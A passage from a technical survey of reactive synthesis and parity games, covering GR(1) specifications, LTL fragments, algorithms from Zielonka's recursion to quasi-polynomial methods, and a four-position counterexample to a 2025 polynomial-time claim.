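The generated circuit for 10 masters was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters. Synthesis time and circuit size also depended on how the engineers wrote the specification. Adding one variable for the current owner's request let the tool handle considerably more masters. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010) gives a more complete and compact specification, which Bloem and colleagues say allows more efficient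 synthesis. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2014) still describes large numbers of masters as a difficult problem. It instead synthesizes a component for a single master, and any number of these components can form a ring.

### Early robot controllers

Robotics was another early application. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) generate a controller from a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task in a fragment of LTL. The tasks include search and rescue, area coverage and collision avoidance, and the robot's behaviour can depend on its sensor readings. Bloem and colleagues mention a related controller for cars that autonomously search for parking.

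These controllers combine a discrete strategy with continuous control of the movement, so the game can be small. For example, a map with 16 regions needs four bits and ten yes-or-no sensors need ten more, which gives 16,384 assignments. By comparison, the requests, lock requests and grants of 12 bus masters alone have 69 billion assignments. If the continuous part provably brings the robot to the next region, the game also avoids the problem of a drone that flies forward forever without leaving its grid cell. But the game stays small only if the regions are coarse. According to Bloem and colleagues, other groups with similar applications had to put extra effort into analysing huge state spaces.

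### What the fragment leaves out

Many formulas outside the basic form can be rewritten in it by adding variables. "Every request eventually gets a grant" becomes GF ¬pending, where the new bit "pending" turns on when there is a request without a grant and turns off at the next grant. In the junction where drivers may give up and turn round, this takes one bit per road. More generally, Bloem and colleagues allow any assumption or guarantee that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, and store the automaton's state in extra variables. For the bus, the rule that nobody may interrupt a four-part transfer needed an automaton with six states, which takes three bits to store.

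The engineer (or another tool) has to supply these automata, and they enlarge the game. Eight "pending" bits multiply *N* by 256 and *N*² by 65,536. If the deterministic automaton for a property is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, writing the property in GR(1) doesn't make that automaton smaller.

Some properties don't fit at all. "The drone eventually stays in its zone for good, and it keeps taking photographs" is FG zone ∧ GF photo, and no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes the FG part. Conditional fairness for each road separately is also outside the fragment, as soon as there are two roads. With failing detectors, the closest GR(1) formula is

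(GF works₁ ∧ … ∧ GF works*ₖ*) → (GF green₁ ∧ … ∧ GF green*ₖ*)

A parity automaton for this formula needs only two cyclic counters, one for the assumptions and one for the guarantees. A step that advances the guarantee counter has priority 2, a step that advances only the assumption counter has priority 1, and all other steps have priority 0. If some guarantee stops recurring, the guarantee counter eventually stops advancing, and the highest recurring priority is then 1 if all assumptions recur and 0 otherwise. Every GR(1) objective therefore needs three priorities and *a* · *g* states.

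| Objective for *k* roads | States, 4 roads | States, 8 roads | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint implication (GR(1)) | 16 | 64 | 3 |
| A separate implication for each road | 24 | 40,320 | 2*k* + 1 |

However, the joint implication is much weaker than separate implications. If a single detector fails permanently, the assumption is false and the controller may keep every road on red forever. With separate implications, the other roads would still have to get green lights. Extra variables can't make the separate implications expressible in GR(1), because a deterministic automaton for them needs more than three priorities, no matter how many states it has.

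Bloem and colleagues argue from their experience with hardware that specifications outside GR(1) are not very common. In *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem also call the fragment a good compromise between expressiveness and performance, and they extend it to integers and real numbers. Experience with hardware may not apply to learning agents, whose sensors and motors can fail one at a time.

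### Winning by breaking an assumption

An implication is true when its left side is false, so the system can also win by making an assumption fail. In the junction, suppose a car is stuck while road 1 has green. If the controller leaves road 1 on green forever, the car never gets out, GF clear is false, and the controller meets the specification even though no other road ever gets a green. Switching to red to let the car out also meets it. Both moves stay within round 1, so the algorithm may return either controller. A shield that permitted every move within a round would let an agent keep the car stuck.

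Safety rules can cause a similar problem. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must keep *x* on and make *x* and *y* equal infinitely often. The system must copy *x* to *y* and turn *y* off infinitely often, which is impossible while *x* stays on. If the specification were a plain implication, in which the environment's conditions together imply the system's, the system could win by setting *y* to the opposite of *x*. This breaks the copying rule, but *x* and *y* are then never equal, so the environment fails its own condition and the implication holds. GR(1) games use a stricter reading, in which the system must follow its transition rules for as long as the environment has followed its own. The example then has no solution, which alerts the engineer to the mistake. The strict reading doesn't help with the stuck car, because that controller follows every transition rule.

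Even an honest controller may do anything once the environment has violated a transition rule. For liveness assumptions, *Robustness in the presence of liveness* proposes specifying how many guarantees the system must still fulfil for each number of violated assumptions. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) instead looks for robot plans that cooperate with the environment.

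### Other fragments of LTL

Another approach restricts which operators a formula may use, rather than its overall shape as GR(1) does. Alur and La Torre studied this approach in *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments*, for games whose model is a separate, explicitly listed graph. Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan settled several open cases in *Playing Games with Boxes and Diamonds*.

In the table, PSPACE is the class of problems solvable in polynomial space, EXPSPACE those solvable in exponential space, and EXPTIME those solvable in singly exponential time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. The last four rows allow "not", "and" and "or" at the top level and restrict only the formulas below it.

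| Objective | Deciding who wins |
|---|---|
| Conjunction of GF conditions | polynomial time |
| GR(1) | polynomial time |
| Conjunction of conditions GF *p* → GF *q* | coNP-complete |
| Any Boolean combination of GF conditions | PSPACE-complete |
| F and "and" | PSPACE-complete |
| F, X and "and" | EXPTIME-complete |
| F, "and" and "or", with or without X | EXPSPACE-complete |
| F and G nested freely, without X or U | 2EXPTIME-complete |

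The fragment with F and conjunction suits tasks that an agent performs once, such as "visit A and then B, and never enter C". The deterministic automaton can have exponentially many states, but it only moves forward through the task, so its longest path without a repeated state is linear in the formula's length. Alur and La Torre show that a Büchi game with *n* positions can be solved in O(*d* log *n*) space, where *d* is the length of the longest path without a repeated position. Their algorithm explores one play at a time and stops each one when a position repeats.

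Adding X makes these paths exponentially long. For example, G(*p* → Xⁿ *q*) requires *q* exactly *n* steps after every *p*, so the automaton must remember which of the last *n* steps satisfied *p*, and there are 2^*n* possibilities.

Forbidding X and U but allowing F and G to nest lowers the complexity of model checking from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, but Alur and colleagues prove that games remain as hard as for full LTL. Their proof again encodes a Turing machine. Without X, a formula can check only that symbols appear in a certain order, possibly with gaps, so it can't directly read a cell's number. They therefore write each cell's content between two numbers, one that counts up from the first cell and one that counts down to the last. Cell 5 of 16, counting from 0, has a 5 before its content and a 10 after it. Even with gaps, the bits of the 5 can't all appear in order in the cells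 before cell 5, and the bits of the 10 can't in the cells after it, so only cell 5's content can fit between the two numbers.

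## 1991 to 2017: parity games and the quasi-polynomial algorithm

Objectives outside GR(1) can lead to parity games with more than three priorities. The four-road junction with failing detectors and a separate implication for each road gives a game with nine priorities and up to 2.4 million positions. For a game of that size, the classical bound of O(*m* · *n*^(*d*−1)) is about 10^51 times the number of edges. Between 1991 and 2017, researchers reduced the exponent from about *d* to about log₂ *d*.

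Papers on parity games usually put priorities on positions rather than edges, and the games below follow that convention. Pairing each position with the priority of the edge just taken converts a game with priorities on edges into this form and multiplies the number of positions by at most *d*.

### Strategies without memory

A controller for the junction needs memory, but in the product game the automaton's state provides it. Emerson and Jutla (1991), in *Tree Automata, Mu-Calculus and Determinacy*, proved that no further memory is necessary. The winner of a parity game always has a positional strategy, which picks the same edge from a given position regardless of earlier moves. This property is called positional determinacy.

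*Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, the paper by Calude, Jain and colleagues that introduced the 2017 algorithm, gives a short proof that a system that can win can do so by committing to one edge at each position. Suppose the system can win, but at some position it has two edges and would lose if it had to commit to either of them. The environment then has a winning strategy against each commitment. Whenever the system takes one of the edges, the environment resumes the game for that edge where it left off. The priorities that recur in the whole play are those that recur in at least one of the two games. The highest recurring priority in each game is odd, so the highest in the whole play is also odd and the environment wins. This contradicts the assumption that the system can win, so the system can commit to one of the edges. The same argument applies to the next position where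 it has a choice.

The argument fails when the objective is to take each of two loops infinitely often, because mixing a losing play that takes only the first loop with one that takes only the second produces a winning play.

A positional strategy is short, with one edge for each of the system's positions. Anyone can check it in polynomial time by deleting the system's other edges and searching for a reachable loop whose highest priority is odd. Deciding whether the system wins is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. The problem is also in coNP, because the environment has a positional strategy wherever it wins, which gives "no" answers such certificates too. Jurdzinski (1998), in *Deciding the Winner in Parity Games is in UP ∩ co-Up*, showed that the problem is in both UP and coUP, so every answer has exactly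 one valid certificate. A game can have several winning strategies, so his certificates are the unique values of a related game with numerical payoffs.

Solving parity games is thus very unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP and coNP would then be equal. Jurdziński and Lazić (2017), in *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games*, compare the problem to linear programming and primality testing, which were known to be in NP and coNP for many years before anyone found polynomial-time algorithms. Integer factoring is also in both classes and still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Emerson and Jutla's question of whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time was still open in 2017.

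### Zielonka's recursive algorithm

In 1998 Wiesław Zielonka adapted a method of McNaughton's into a short recursive algorithm for parity games. It solves the following six-position game in four steps.

| Position | Who moves | Priority | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | environment | 4 | B, D |
| B | system | 1 | C |
| C | environment | 3 | B, F |
| D | system | 2 | A, E |
| E | environment | 1 | D |
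| F | system | 3 | A, D |

1. The highest priority is 4, at A. The algorithm provisionally treats the system's attractor to A as won. This is {A, D, E, F}, because D and F have edges to A and E's only edge leads to D. B and C are left.
2. The algorithm solves the game on B and C recursively. Its highest priority is 3, and B's only edge leads to C, so the environment wins from both positions.
3. The environment also wins from B and C in the full game, because the system can't leave them. The algorithm computes the environment's attractor to {B, C}. A joins it, since the environment can move from A to B, but D doesn't, since the system can move to E. The algorithm removes A, B and C.
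4. In the remaining game, D leads only to E, E only to D, and F only to D. The highest priority is now 3, at F, but no other position leads to F, so the environment's attractor is just {F}. On D and E the highest priority is 2, so the system wins from both. It also wins from F by moving to D.

The winning region is {D, E, F}. The system loses if it moves from D to A, even though A has priority 4, because the environment then moves to B.

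The provisional assumption in step 1 was wrong for A, and correcting such mistakes accounts for most of the running time. Parys (2019), in *Parity Games*, describes the environment's winning region as a series of layers. From the first layer, the environment can win without visiting the highest priority; from the second, it can win with at most one visit; and so on. The algorithm removes one layer at a time, making a recursive call for each. There can be up to *n* layers, and each call may have to repeat this process for the next lower priority, so every priority adds a factor of *n* to the running time.

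Zielonka's algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case when the number of priorities is unlimited. *Zielonka's Recursive Algorithm* (2013) constructs games with *n* positions on which it takes on the order of 2^(*n*/3) steps. For a million positions, that number has about 100,000 digits.

### Small progress measures

The GR(1) algorithm stores rounds, which the controller uses to measure how far it is from the next guarantee. Small progress measures, which Marcin Jurdziński introduced in 2000, are labels on the positions that extend this idea to any number of priorities.

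Srivathsan's lecture notes, *Solving parity games using progress measures*, begin with the case of two priorities, 1 and 2. Each position gets a number, and the number must fall on every step from a position of priority 1. Steps from a position of priority 2 are unrestricted. If the numbers obey this rule, every loop contains a position of priority 2, because on a loop with only priority 1 the number would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value.

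With four priorities the label is a pair (*x*₃, *x*₁), with one number for each odd priority. To compare two pairs, the algorithm looks at *x*₃ first and uses *x*₁ only to break ties. The rule depends on the priority of the position that the play leaves:

- From priority 1, the pair must fall.
- From priority 2, *x*₃ must not rise, but *x*₁ may take any value.
- From priority 3, *x*₃ must fall.
- From priority 4, both numbers may take any value.

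At the system's positions one edge has to obey the rule, and at the environment's positions every edge has to.

To find the labels, the algorithm starts by labeling every position (0, 0). As long as some label breaks the rule, the algorithm raises it to the smallest value that satisfies the rule. Each number in a label can be at most the count of positions with its priority, which is 2 for both numbers in the six-position game. If a label would have to go higher, the algorithm marks the position as lost, and no rule allows a move to a lost position.

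In the six-position game, C's *x*₃ must be greater than B's, and B's pair must be greater than C's. Raising one label therefore forces the other up until *x*₃ exceeds 2, so both positions are lost. A is also lost, because the environment can move from A to B. The other labels settle at (0, 0) for D, (0, 1) for E and (1, 0) for F. The system wins by taking only edges that obey the rule, so it moves from D to E and from F to D.

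Labels never decrease, so the number of possible labels limits the total work. *Strategy Derivation for Small Progress Measures* (2014) gives a version of the algorithm that finds winning strategies for both players in time O(*d* · *m* · (*n*/⌊*d*/2⌋)^⌊*d*/2⌋). The exponent is half the number of priorities because even priorities need no counter.

Schewe later reduced the exponent to about *d*/3 by combining progress measures with a technique that Jurdziński, Paterson and Zwick developed for games with many priorities. Their algorithm first searches exhaustively for dominions with at most about √*n* positions. A dominion is a set of positions within which one player can win without leaving the set. The algorithm uses Zielonka's recursion only when there is no dominion that small, so each correction removes a large part of the game. The running time is *n*^O(√*n*), which is subexponential.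 For a million positions, *n*^√*n* is 10^6000. Petersson and Vorobyov had already found a randomized algorithm with a similar bound.

### A short statistic of the play

The 2017 algorithm of Calude and colleagues relies on positional determinacy. If the system follows a positional winning strategy, the highest priority on every loop in the play is even, since the environment could otherwise repeat the loop forever and win. The winner is therefore clear as soon as the play closes a loop. But finding the highest priority on that loop requires a record of the positions visited so far, and there are far too many possible records to include in the game.

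Calude and colleagues replace this record with about log *n* numbers, which they call a statistic. The numbers describe chains of visited positions. A chain lists positions in the order of their visits, possibly with gaps, such that the highest priority from each entry to the next, both included, is even. A chain with more than *n* entries must contain some position twice, and the highest priority between these two visits is even. (Calude and colleagues require more than 2*n* entries, because in their games either player may be the one to move at a given position.)

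The statistic consists of numbers *b*₀, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. If *b*ᵢ is 0, the statistic describes no chain of length 2^*i*. Otherwise the play contains such a chain, and *b*ᵢ is the highest priority seen from the end of that chain onward. The longer chains it describes come earlier in the play than the shorter ones. The algorithm doesn't store the chains.

When the play reaches a position of priority *b*, the algorithm looks for the largest *i* that meets one of two conditions:

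- **Join:** *b* is even, *b*ᵢ is 0 or odd, and all the numbers before *b*ᵢ are even and not 0.
- **Raise:** *b*ᵢ is not 0 and is smaller than *b*.

It then sets *b*ᵢ to *b* and all earlier numbers to 0. If no *i* meets either condition, nothing changes. Joining chains works like carrying in a binary counter, because chains of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, together with the new position, form a chain whose length is the next power of two.

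For example, a game that models a drone might have three positions. While the drone is on patrol (priority 2), the environment decides whether it continues or its battery runs low. When the battery is low (priority 3), the system decides whether the drone resumes its patrol or charges. After charging (priority 4), the drone returns to patrol. The system wins if the battery runs low only finitely often or the drone charges infinitely often. The statistic is full once *b*₂ is nonzero, because a chain of four entries is longer than the number of positions.

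Suppose the system always charges when the battery is low.

| Step | Position | Priority | *b*₂ | *b*₁ | *b*₀ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | patrol | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | new chain of one |
| 2 | patrol | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | join into a chain of two |
| 3 | low | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | raise |
| 4 | charge | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | raise |
| 5 | patrol | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | new chain of one |
| 6 | low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | raise |
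| 7 | charge | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | raise |
| 8 | patrol | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | join into a chain of four |

The final chain is the four visits to "patrol". The highest priority from each visit to the next is 2, then 4, then 4. After step 3, the odd value of *b*₁ prevents the chain of two from joining a longer one. The value becomes even again only when the drone charges.

If the system instead resumes the patrol whenever the battery runs low, and the environment drains the battery after every patrol, the priorities are 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on. The number *b*₀ then alternates between 2 and 3, and the statistic never fills up.

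The statistic can be slow to fill. At step 2, when the drone continues its patrol, it has completed a loop whose highest priority is even, but the statistic doesn't fill until step 8. This delay doesn't affect the result, because the algorithm only needs the statistic to fill eventually in every play that follows a positional winning strategy.

### Why a full statistic proves a win

If the statistic is full, the play contains a loop whose highest priority is even. No such loop could occur if the environment were following a positional winning strategy, since the system could repeat the loop forever and win. So if the system can fill the statistic no matter what the environment does, the environment has no positional winning strategy. By positional determinacy, the system then wins the parity game.

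For the converse, suppose the system follows a positional winning strategy. Then the highest priority that recurs forever, *c*, is even. Calude and colleagues read the statistic as a binary number, with a 1 for each entry that is even and at least *c*, and a 0 for every other entry. Once priorities above *c* stop occurring, this number is larger at each visit to *c* than at the previous one, so the statistic must fill up. In the drone example, *c* is 4, and the number is 2 after the first charge and 3 after the second.

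*A short proof of correctness of the quasi-polynomial time algorithm* (2017) gives another proof of the same equivalence.

### From parity to reachability

The algorithm combines the game with the statistic the way synthesis combines a model with an automaton. Each position of the new game pairs a position of the parity game with a statistic, and every move updates both. The system wins if it reaches a pair whose statistic is full. The new game has no priorities, and computing one attractor solves it in linear time. A position of the parity game is winning if the system wins the new game from that position with an empty statistic.

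Earlier work by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz also turned the parity condition into a simpler one by adding a memory with a counter for each odd priority. According to Jurdziński and Lazić, this earlier automaton can need on the order of (*n*/*d*)^(*d*/2) states, while the statistics of Calude and colleagues need only *n*^O(log *d*).

A statistic has about log *n* numbers of about log *d* bits each. There are therefore at most about *n*^(log *d* + 5) pairs of a statistic and a current position, each with up to *n* moves, so the running time is O(*n*^(log *d* + 6)). This is quasi-polynomial because *d* never has to exceed *n*. For a million positions, even with a million priorities, the bound is about 10^156, compared with 10^6000 for *n*^√*n*.

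If *d* is at most log *n*, a more careful count gives a polynomial bound:

1. Ignore the zeros for now. The other numbers never decrease from *b*₀ upwards, because a longer chain ends earlier, so its number covers everything that happened since.
2. Adding *i* to each *b*ᵢ makes the numbers strictly increasing, so they form a subset of the numbers from 1 to about 2 log *n*. There are about 2^(2 log *n*) = *n*² such subsets.
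3. One more bit per number records which entries are zero. This adds a factor of about 2^(log *n*) = *n*.
4. With *n* choices for the current position, there are O(*n*⁴) pairs. Each has at most *n* moves, so solving the game takes O(*n*⁵) time.

If *d* is greater than log *n*, then *n* is less than 2^*d*, so *n*^(log *d* + 6) is less than 2^(*d* log *d* + 6*d*). Adding the bounds for the two cases gives O(*n*⁵ + 2^(*d* log *d* + 6*d*)), which holds for every *n* and *d*. Parity games are therefore fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the exponent of *n* does not depend on the number of priorities, which only affects a separate term. In the earlier bounds of the form *n*^(*d*/2) or *n*^(*d*/3), the exponent grew in proportion to *d*.

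The new algorithm has two practical disadvantages compared with progress measures. Jurdziński and Lazić point out that it needs quasi-polynomial memory on every input, because it constructs the larger game before solving it. It also doesn't directly produce a positional strategy, because the system's best move may depend on the statistic. To find one, Calude and colleagues forbid half the moves at some position, solve the game again, and switch to the other half if the system no longer wins. This takes about *n* log *n* rounds, or 20 million for a million positions.

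### How many priorities make the new algorithm worthwhile

For a game with a million positions and four priorities, the general bound *n*^(log *d* + 6) is *n*⁸, or 10^48. The small progress measures algorithm has at most about 500,000² = 2.5 × 10^11 labels per position. Its bound is this number times the number of edges and the number of priorities, which comes to 10^19 with ten edges per position.

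This comparison is unfair to the new algorithm, because four is less than log *n*, which is about 20, so the bound *n*⁵ = 10^30 also applies. Even that bound is much too high, since it allows a million edges per position. Comparing the number of labels with the number of statistics is more informative, because both are multiplied by the number of edges. The last column of the table counts the statistics that can occur before one is full, for whichever player has fewer. This count relies on the fact that the nonzero numbers never decrease and the lowest priority never enters the statistic.

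| Priorities | General 2017 bound | Progress-measure bound, 10 edges per position | Labels per position | Statistics per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^42 | 2 × 10^13 | 1 million | 1.05 million |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^13 | 1 million | 11.5 million |
| 4 | 10^48 | 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 72 million |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10^51 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 1.3 billion |
| 10 | 8.5 × 10^55 | 3.2 × 10^34 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 84 billion |
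| 22 | 5.7 × 10^62 | 7.7 × 10^62 | 3.5 × 10^54 | 2.6 × 10^14 |

Judged by its general bound, the 2017 algorithm is faster than progress measures only when a game has at least 22 priorities. The crossover falls to ten priorities with the bound *n*⁵, and to four with the number of statistics. *An Ordered Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time* (Fearnley, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gives a refined bound that also puts the crossover at four. Its version of the algorithm takes O(*m* · *n* · (log *n*)^(*d*−1)) time for a fixed number of priorities *d*. That is about 8 × 10^16 for four priorities, compared with 10^19 for progress measures, and about 4 × 10^15 for three priorities, compared with 3 × 10^13.

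In these comparisons, the new algorithm has no advantage for the objectives that shields most often use. A Büchi objective has two priorities and a GR(1) objective has three, and the older methods already solve both in worst-case time proportional to *m* · *n*.

An objective with a separate implication for each of *k* roads has 2*k* + 1 priorities, so the new algorithm has a clear advantage in the worst case. With four roads and 2.4 million positions, there are up to 1.3 × 10^23 possible labels per position but only about 2.1 × 10^11 possible statistics. However, the larger game could have about 5 × 10^17 pairs of a position and a statistic, far too many to store. The progress-measure algorithm stores only one label of four numbers per position, a few dozen megabytes in total, and it can finish long before the labels reach their limits.

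Games from LTL synthesis usually have few priorities for their size. Piterman's determinization of a Büchi automaton with ten states has at most 20 priorities and 7.3 × 10^16 states. The base-2 logarithm of that number of states is 56, well above 20, so the bound *n*⁵ applies if the automaton is close to that size. A large environment model also helps to meet the condition, since a million positions are enough for 19 priorities. The exponent for such games does not depend on the formula, but even a linear-time algorithm would take too long on 7.3 × 10^16 positions.

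## 2017 to 2026: faster parity game algorithms in theory and in practice

Calude and colleagues' algorithm needs a lot of memory because it stores every pair of position and statistic. Within months, two groups found quasi-polynomial algorithms that store only one label per position.

### One short label per position

Fearnley, Jain and colleagues used the statistic as a progress measure. Their algorithm keeps one statistic for each position and works backwards along the edges, updating a position's statistic whenever those of its successors make this necessary. However, the better of two statistics can become the worse one after a move, so comparing them doesn't reliably show which move is best. Fearnley and colleagues therefore let the opponent worsen the statistic before each move and proved that this extra power never changes the winner.

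Jurdziński and Lazić kept the older small progress measures but shortened the labels. A label (*x*₃, *x*₁) works like an address in a tree, where *x*₃ selects a branch and *x*₁ a leaf on that branch. A solution for *n* positions uses at most *n* leaves, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the older algorithm allows every combination of numbers. Jurdziński and Lazić replace the numbers with strings of bits:

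1. Find the branch that contains the middle leaf and give it the empty string.
2. Give the branches to its left strings that start with 0, and those to its right strings that start with 1. Each side has at most half the leaves. Choose the remaining bits on each side in the same way.
3. Repeat the procedure for the next level inside each branch.

Each bit at least halves the number of remaining leaves, so an address has at most log₂ *n* bits in total, however many levels the tree has. With three leaves and two levels, one bit per address is enough, and there are five addresses: (0, –), (–, 0), (–, –), (–, 1) and (1, –), where the dash stands for the empty string. The older labels would allow nine combinations.

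For a million positions, an address needs at most 19 bits. With *h* odd priorities, the number of addresses is the sum of 2^*i* · C(*i* + *h* − 1, *h* − 1) for *i* from 0 to 19, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

| Priorities | Labels (2000) | Statistics (Calude and colleagues) | Addresses (Jurdziński and Lazić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 72 million | 20 million |
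| 6 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 1.3 billion | 200 million |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 84 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 22 | 3.5 × 10^54 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^13 |

The four-road junction with failing detectors has four odd priorities, so each of its 2.4 million positions has fewer than 8 billion possible addresses.

### Registers and smaller recursive calls

In 2018 Karoliina Lehtinen found a different quasi-polynomial algorithm, which gives the system a small set of ranked registers. Each register holds the highest priority seen since a moment the system chose. The system can reset a register at any time. Each reset produces a new priority with the same parity as the number in the register, and registers of higher rank produce higher priorities. The system wins if the highest new priority that recurs infinitely often is even.

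Lehtinen proved that 1 + log₂ *n* registers are enough for the system to win this game whenever it can win the original one. A game with any number of priorities can therefore be converted into a larger game with about 2 log₂ *n* priorities. For a game with a million positions, this is about 40 priorities, so the conversion makes the game harder if it started with only four.

However, many games need fewer registers. Daviaud, Jurdziński and Thejaswini showed in 2020 that if *k* registers suffice, a parity game can be solved in time polynomial in *n* and linear in (*d*/(2*k*))^*k*. With ten priorities and two registers, that factor is about 6.

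Parys instead modified Zielonka's recursive algorithm, which makes a recursive call for each layer of the opponent's winning region. The layers don't overlap, so at most one contains more than half the positions. Parys uses this fact to limit the size of the dominions that each call must find. His version makes calls with half the current limit until they find nothing more, then makes one call with the full limit, and then returns to half the limit.

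Only the calls with a halved limit can repeat many times. For a million positions, each player's limit can be halved about 20 times before it falls below one position, which limits how deeply the repeated calls can nest. Zielonka's original algorithm can nest them once per priority. Lehtinen, Schewe and Wojtczak improved the analysis, and their joint paper with Parys gives a bound of *n*^O(log(1 + *d*/log *n*)), about the same as for the other quasi-polynomial algorithms.

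### Why these methods stop at quasi-polynomial

The addresses that Jurdziński and Lazić use form a universal tree, an ordered tree that contains every ordered tree with the same height and at most *n* leaves. For *n* = 3 and two levels, the universal tree has three branches, with one, three and one leaves. A tree with branches of one and two leaves fits into the first two branches, and a tree with three branches of one leaf each uses all three.

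Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues proved in 2019 that universal trees can't be much smaller. Attaching *δ* new leaves to each leaf of a tree that is one level shorter and has at most *n*/*δ* leaves gives a tree with at most *n* leaves, which the universal tree must contain. The universal tree therefore needs enough nodes with at least *δ* leaves each to contain every such shorter tree. Adding these requirements for every *δ* from 1 to *n* gives a lower bound on the total number of leaves.

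For two levels, the lower bound is *n* + *n*/2 + *n*/3 + …, with each term rounded down. For *n* = 3 it is 5, the number of leaves in the tree above. For a million positions it is about 14 million, so the 20 million addresses for four priorities cannot be reduced by much. For a million positions and a million priorities, a general formula from the same argument gives at least 10^91 leaves.

The lower bound also applies to separating automata, which read the priorities of a play. A separating automaton must accept if every loop in the underlying graph of at most *n* positions favours the system, and reject if every loop favours the environment. Calude and colleagues' statistics form such an automaton. According to *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era*, separating automata and universal trees are equivalent, and a later proof based on universal graphs extends the idea to every positionally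 determined objective.

Jurdziński and Morvan (2020) showed that a universal tree can also guide the recursive algorithms. All these methods fix their tree or automaton from *n* and *d* alone, so none of them can become polynomial by using a better tree. This limit doesn't rule out algorithms that adapt to the edges of a particular game, such as strategy improvement, which starts from any strategy and repeatedly switches to better moves.

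### Why exponential algorithms are often faster

Tom van Dijk compared the main algorithms in 2018 with a program called Oink, which runs all of them on the same data structures. Earlier comparisons often used separate tools, so differences in programming could hide differences between algorithms. The test games came from model checking, from checking whether two systems are equivalent, and from random generators. Zielonka's algorithm and priority promotion were among the fastest, although both take exponential time in the worst case. The quasi-polynomial algorithm wasn't competitive.

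Zielonka's exponential algorithm can take far fewer steps than its worst-case bound. For the junction with failing detectors, the bound is about 10^51 times the number of edges, but the algorithm stops after one pass over about 22 million edges. The game's highest priority is 8, which the controller gets by giving a green to the road at the back of the ordered list. The controller can do this from any position by switching to red and then to green for that road, so the algorithm's first attractor covers the whole game.

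The harder version, in which a road can turn green only if its detector worked in the preceding red phase, takes little longer to solve. The environment can now avoid priority 8 by never letting the last road's detector work. The rest of the game can then be solved without that road, and its highest priority is 6. The controller reaches priority 6 by giving a green to the next road from the back, which the environment can again prevent only by switching off a detector. The recursion continues through priorities 4, 2 and 0. The environment cannot win from any position, so the algorithm never has to correct a provisional result, and five attractor computations solve the game.

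Progress measure algorithms can be slow even on very small losing loops. In the six-position game solved earlier, the labels of B and C only had to rise past 2, the number of positions with priority 3. In a game with 500,000 positions of priority 3, the labels of the same two positions could rise about 500,000 times before the algorithm marked them as lost. The shorter addresses hardly help, because the first level of the tree still has about a million branches. A recursive algorithm can solve such a loop by computing a few attractors once it has isolated the loop.

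Priority promotion, which Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero introduced in 2016, avoids some of the repeated work in Zielonka's algorithm. It looks for regions in which one player wins unless the opponent leaves. If the opponent can leave only for higher-priority regions of the same player, the algorithm merges the region into the lowest of these instead of solving it again. A region that the opponent can't leave at all is a dominion, and the algorithm removes it.

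In 2019 van Dijk constructed the Two Counters game, on which priority promotion and many other attractor-based algorithms take exponential time. Its positions simulate two binary counters that repeatedly force the algorithm to undo its progress. An engineer is unlikely to write a specification with this structure by accident, but no theorem rules it out.

*Priority Promotion with Parysian Flair*, by Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and colleagues, combines priority promotion with Parys's algorithm. This was difficult because priority promotion moves regions across levels of the recursion, while Parys's guarantee depends on a different size limit at each level. The hybrid keeps the promotions and still runs in quasi-polynomial time in the worst case. This is more useful for shield synthesis than a better bound alone, because it limits the running time on unusual games while keeping the method that works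 well on ordinary ones.

### A polynomial-time claim that fails on four positions

On 4 November 2025, van der Heijden claimed in *Attractors Is All You Need* to have an algorithm that solves every parity game in O(*n*² · (*n* + *m*)) time. That would answer Emerson and Jutla's question from 1991. The preprint contains a written proof but no machine-checked proof or experiments.

The algorithm looks for a dominion of one player at a time. Adapted to the convention that the highest priority counts, it works as follows:

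1. Take all positions with a priority that favours the player as candidates, and compute the player's attractor to them.
2. In this attractor, find the dangerous positions. These have a priority that favours the opponent, and the player can't force the play from them to a higher priority of its own.
3. Remove every candidate from which the opponent can force the play to a dangerous position or out of the attractor.
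4. Repeat with the remaining candidates until nothing changes, and declare the final attractor won by the player.

Each search needs at most *n* rounds of attractor computations, and there are at most *n* searches, which gives the claimed bound. But the algorithm gives the wrong answer on this game:

| Position | Who moves | Priority | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | environment | 2 | B, C |
| B | system | 2 | A |
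| C | system | 4 | D |
| D | system | 3 | A |

The system wins from every position. Only the environment has a choice, which it makes at A. If it moves to C infinitely often, priority 4 recurs. If it eventually stops, the play alternates between A and B, and the highest recurring priority is 2.

The algorithm tests the environment first. The only candidate is D, and the environment can force the play there from every position by moving from A to C. The only dangerous position is C, and the system can't force the play there from D, because the environment can move to B whenever the play is at A. D therefore remains a candidate, and the algorithm declares that the environment wins all four positions.

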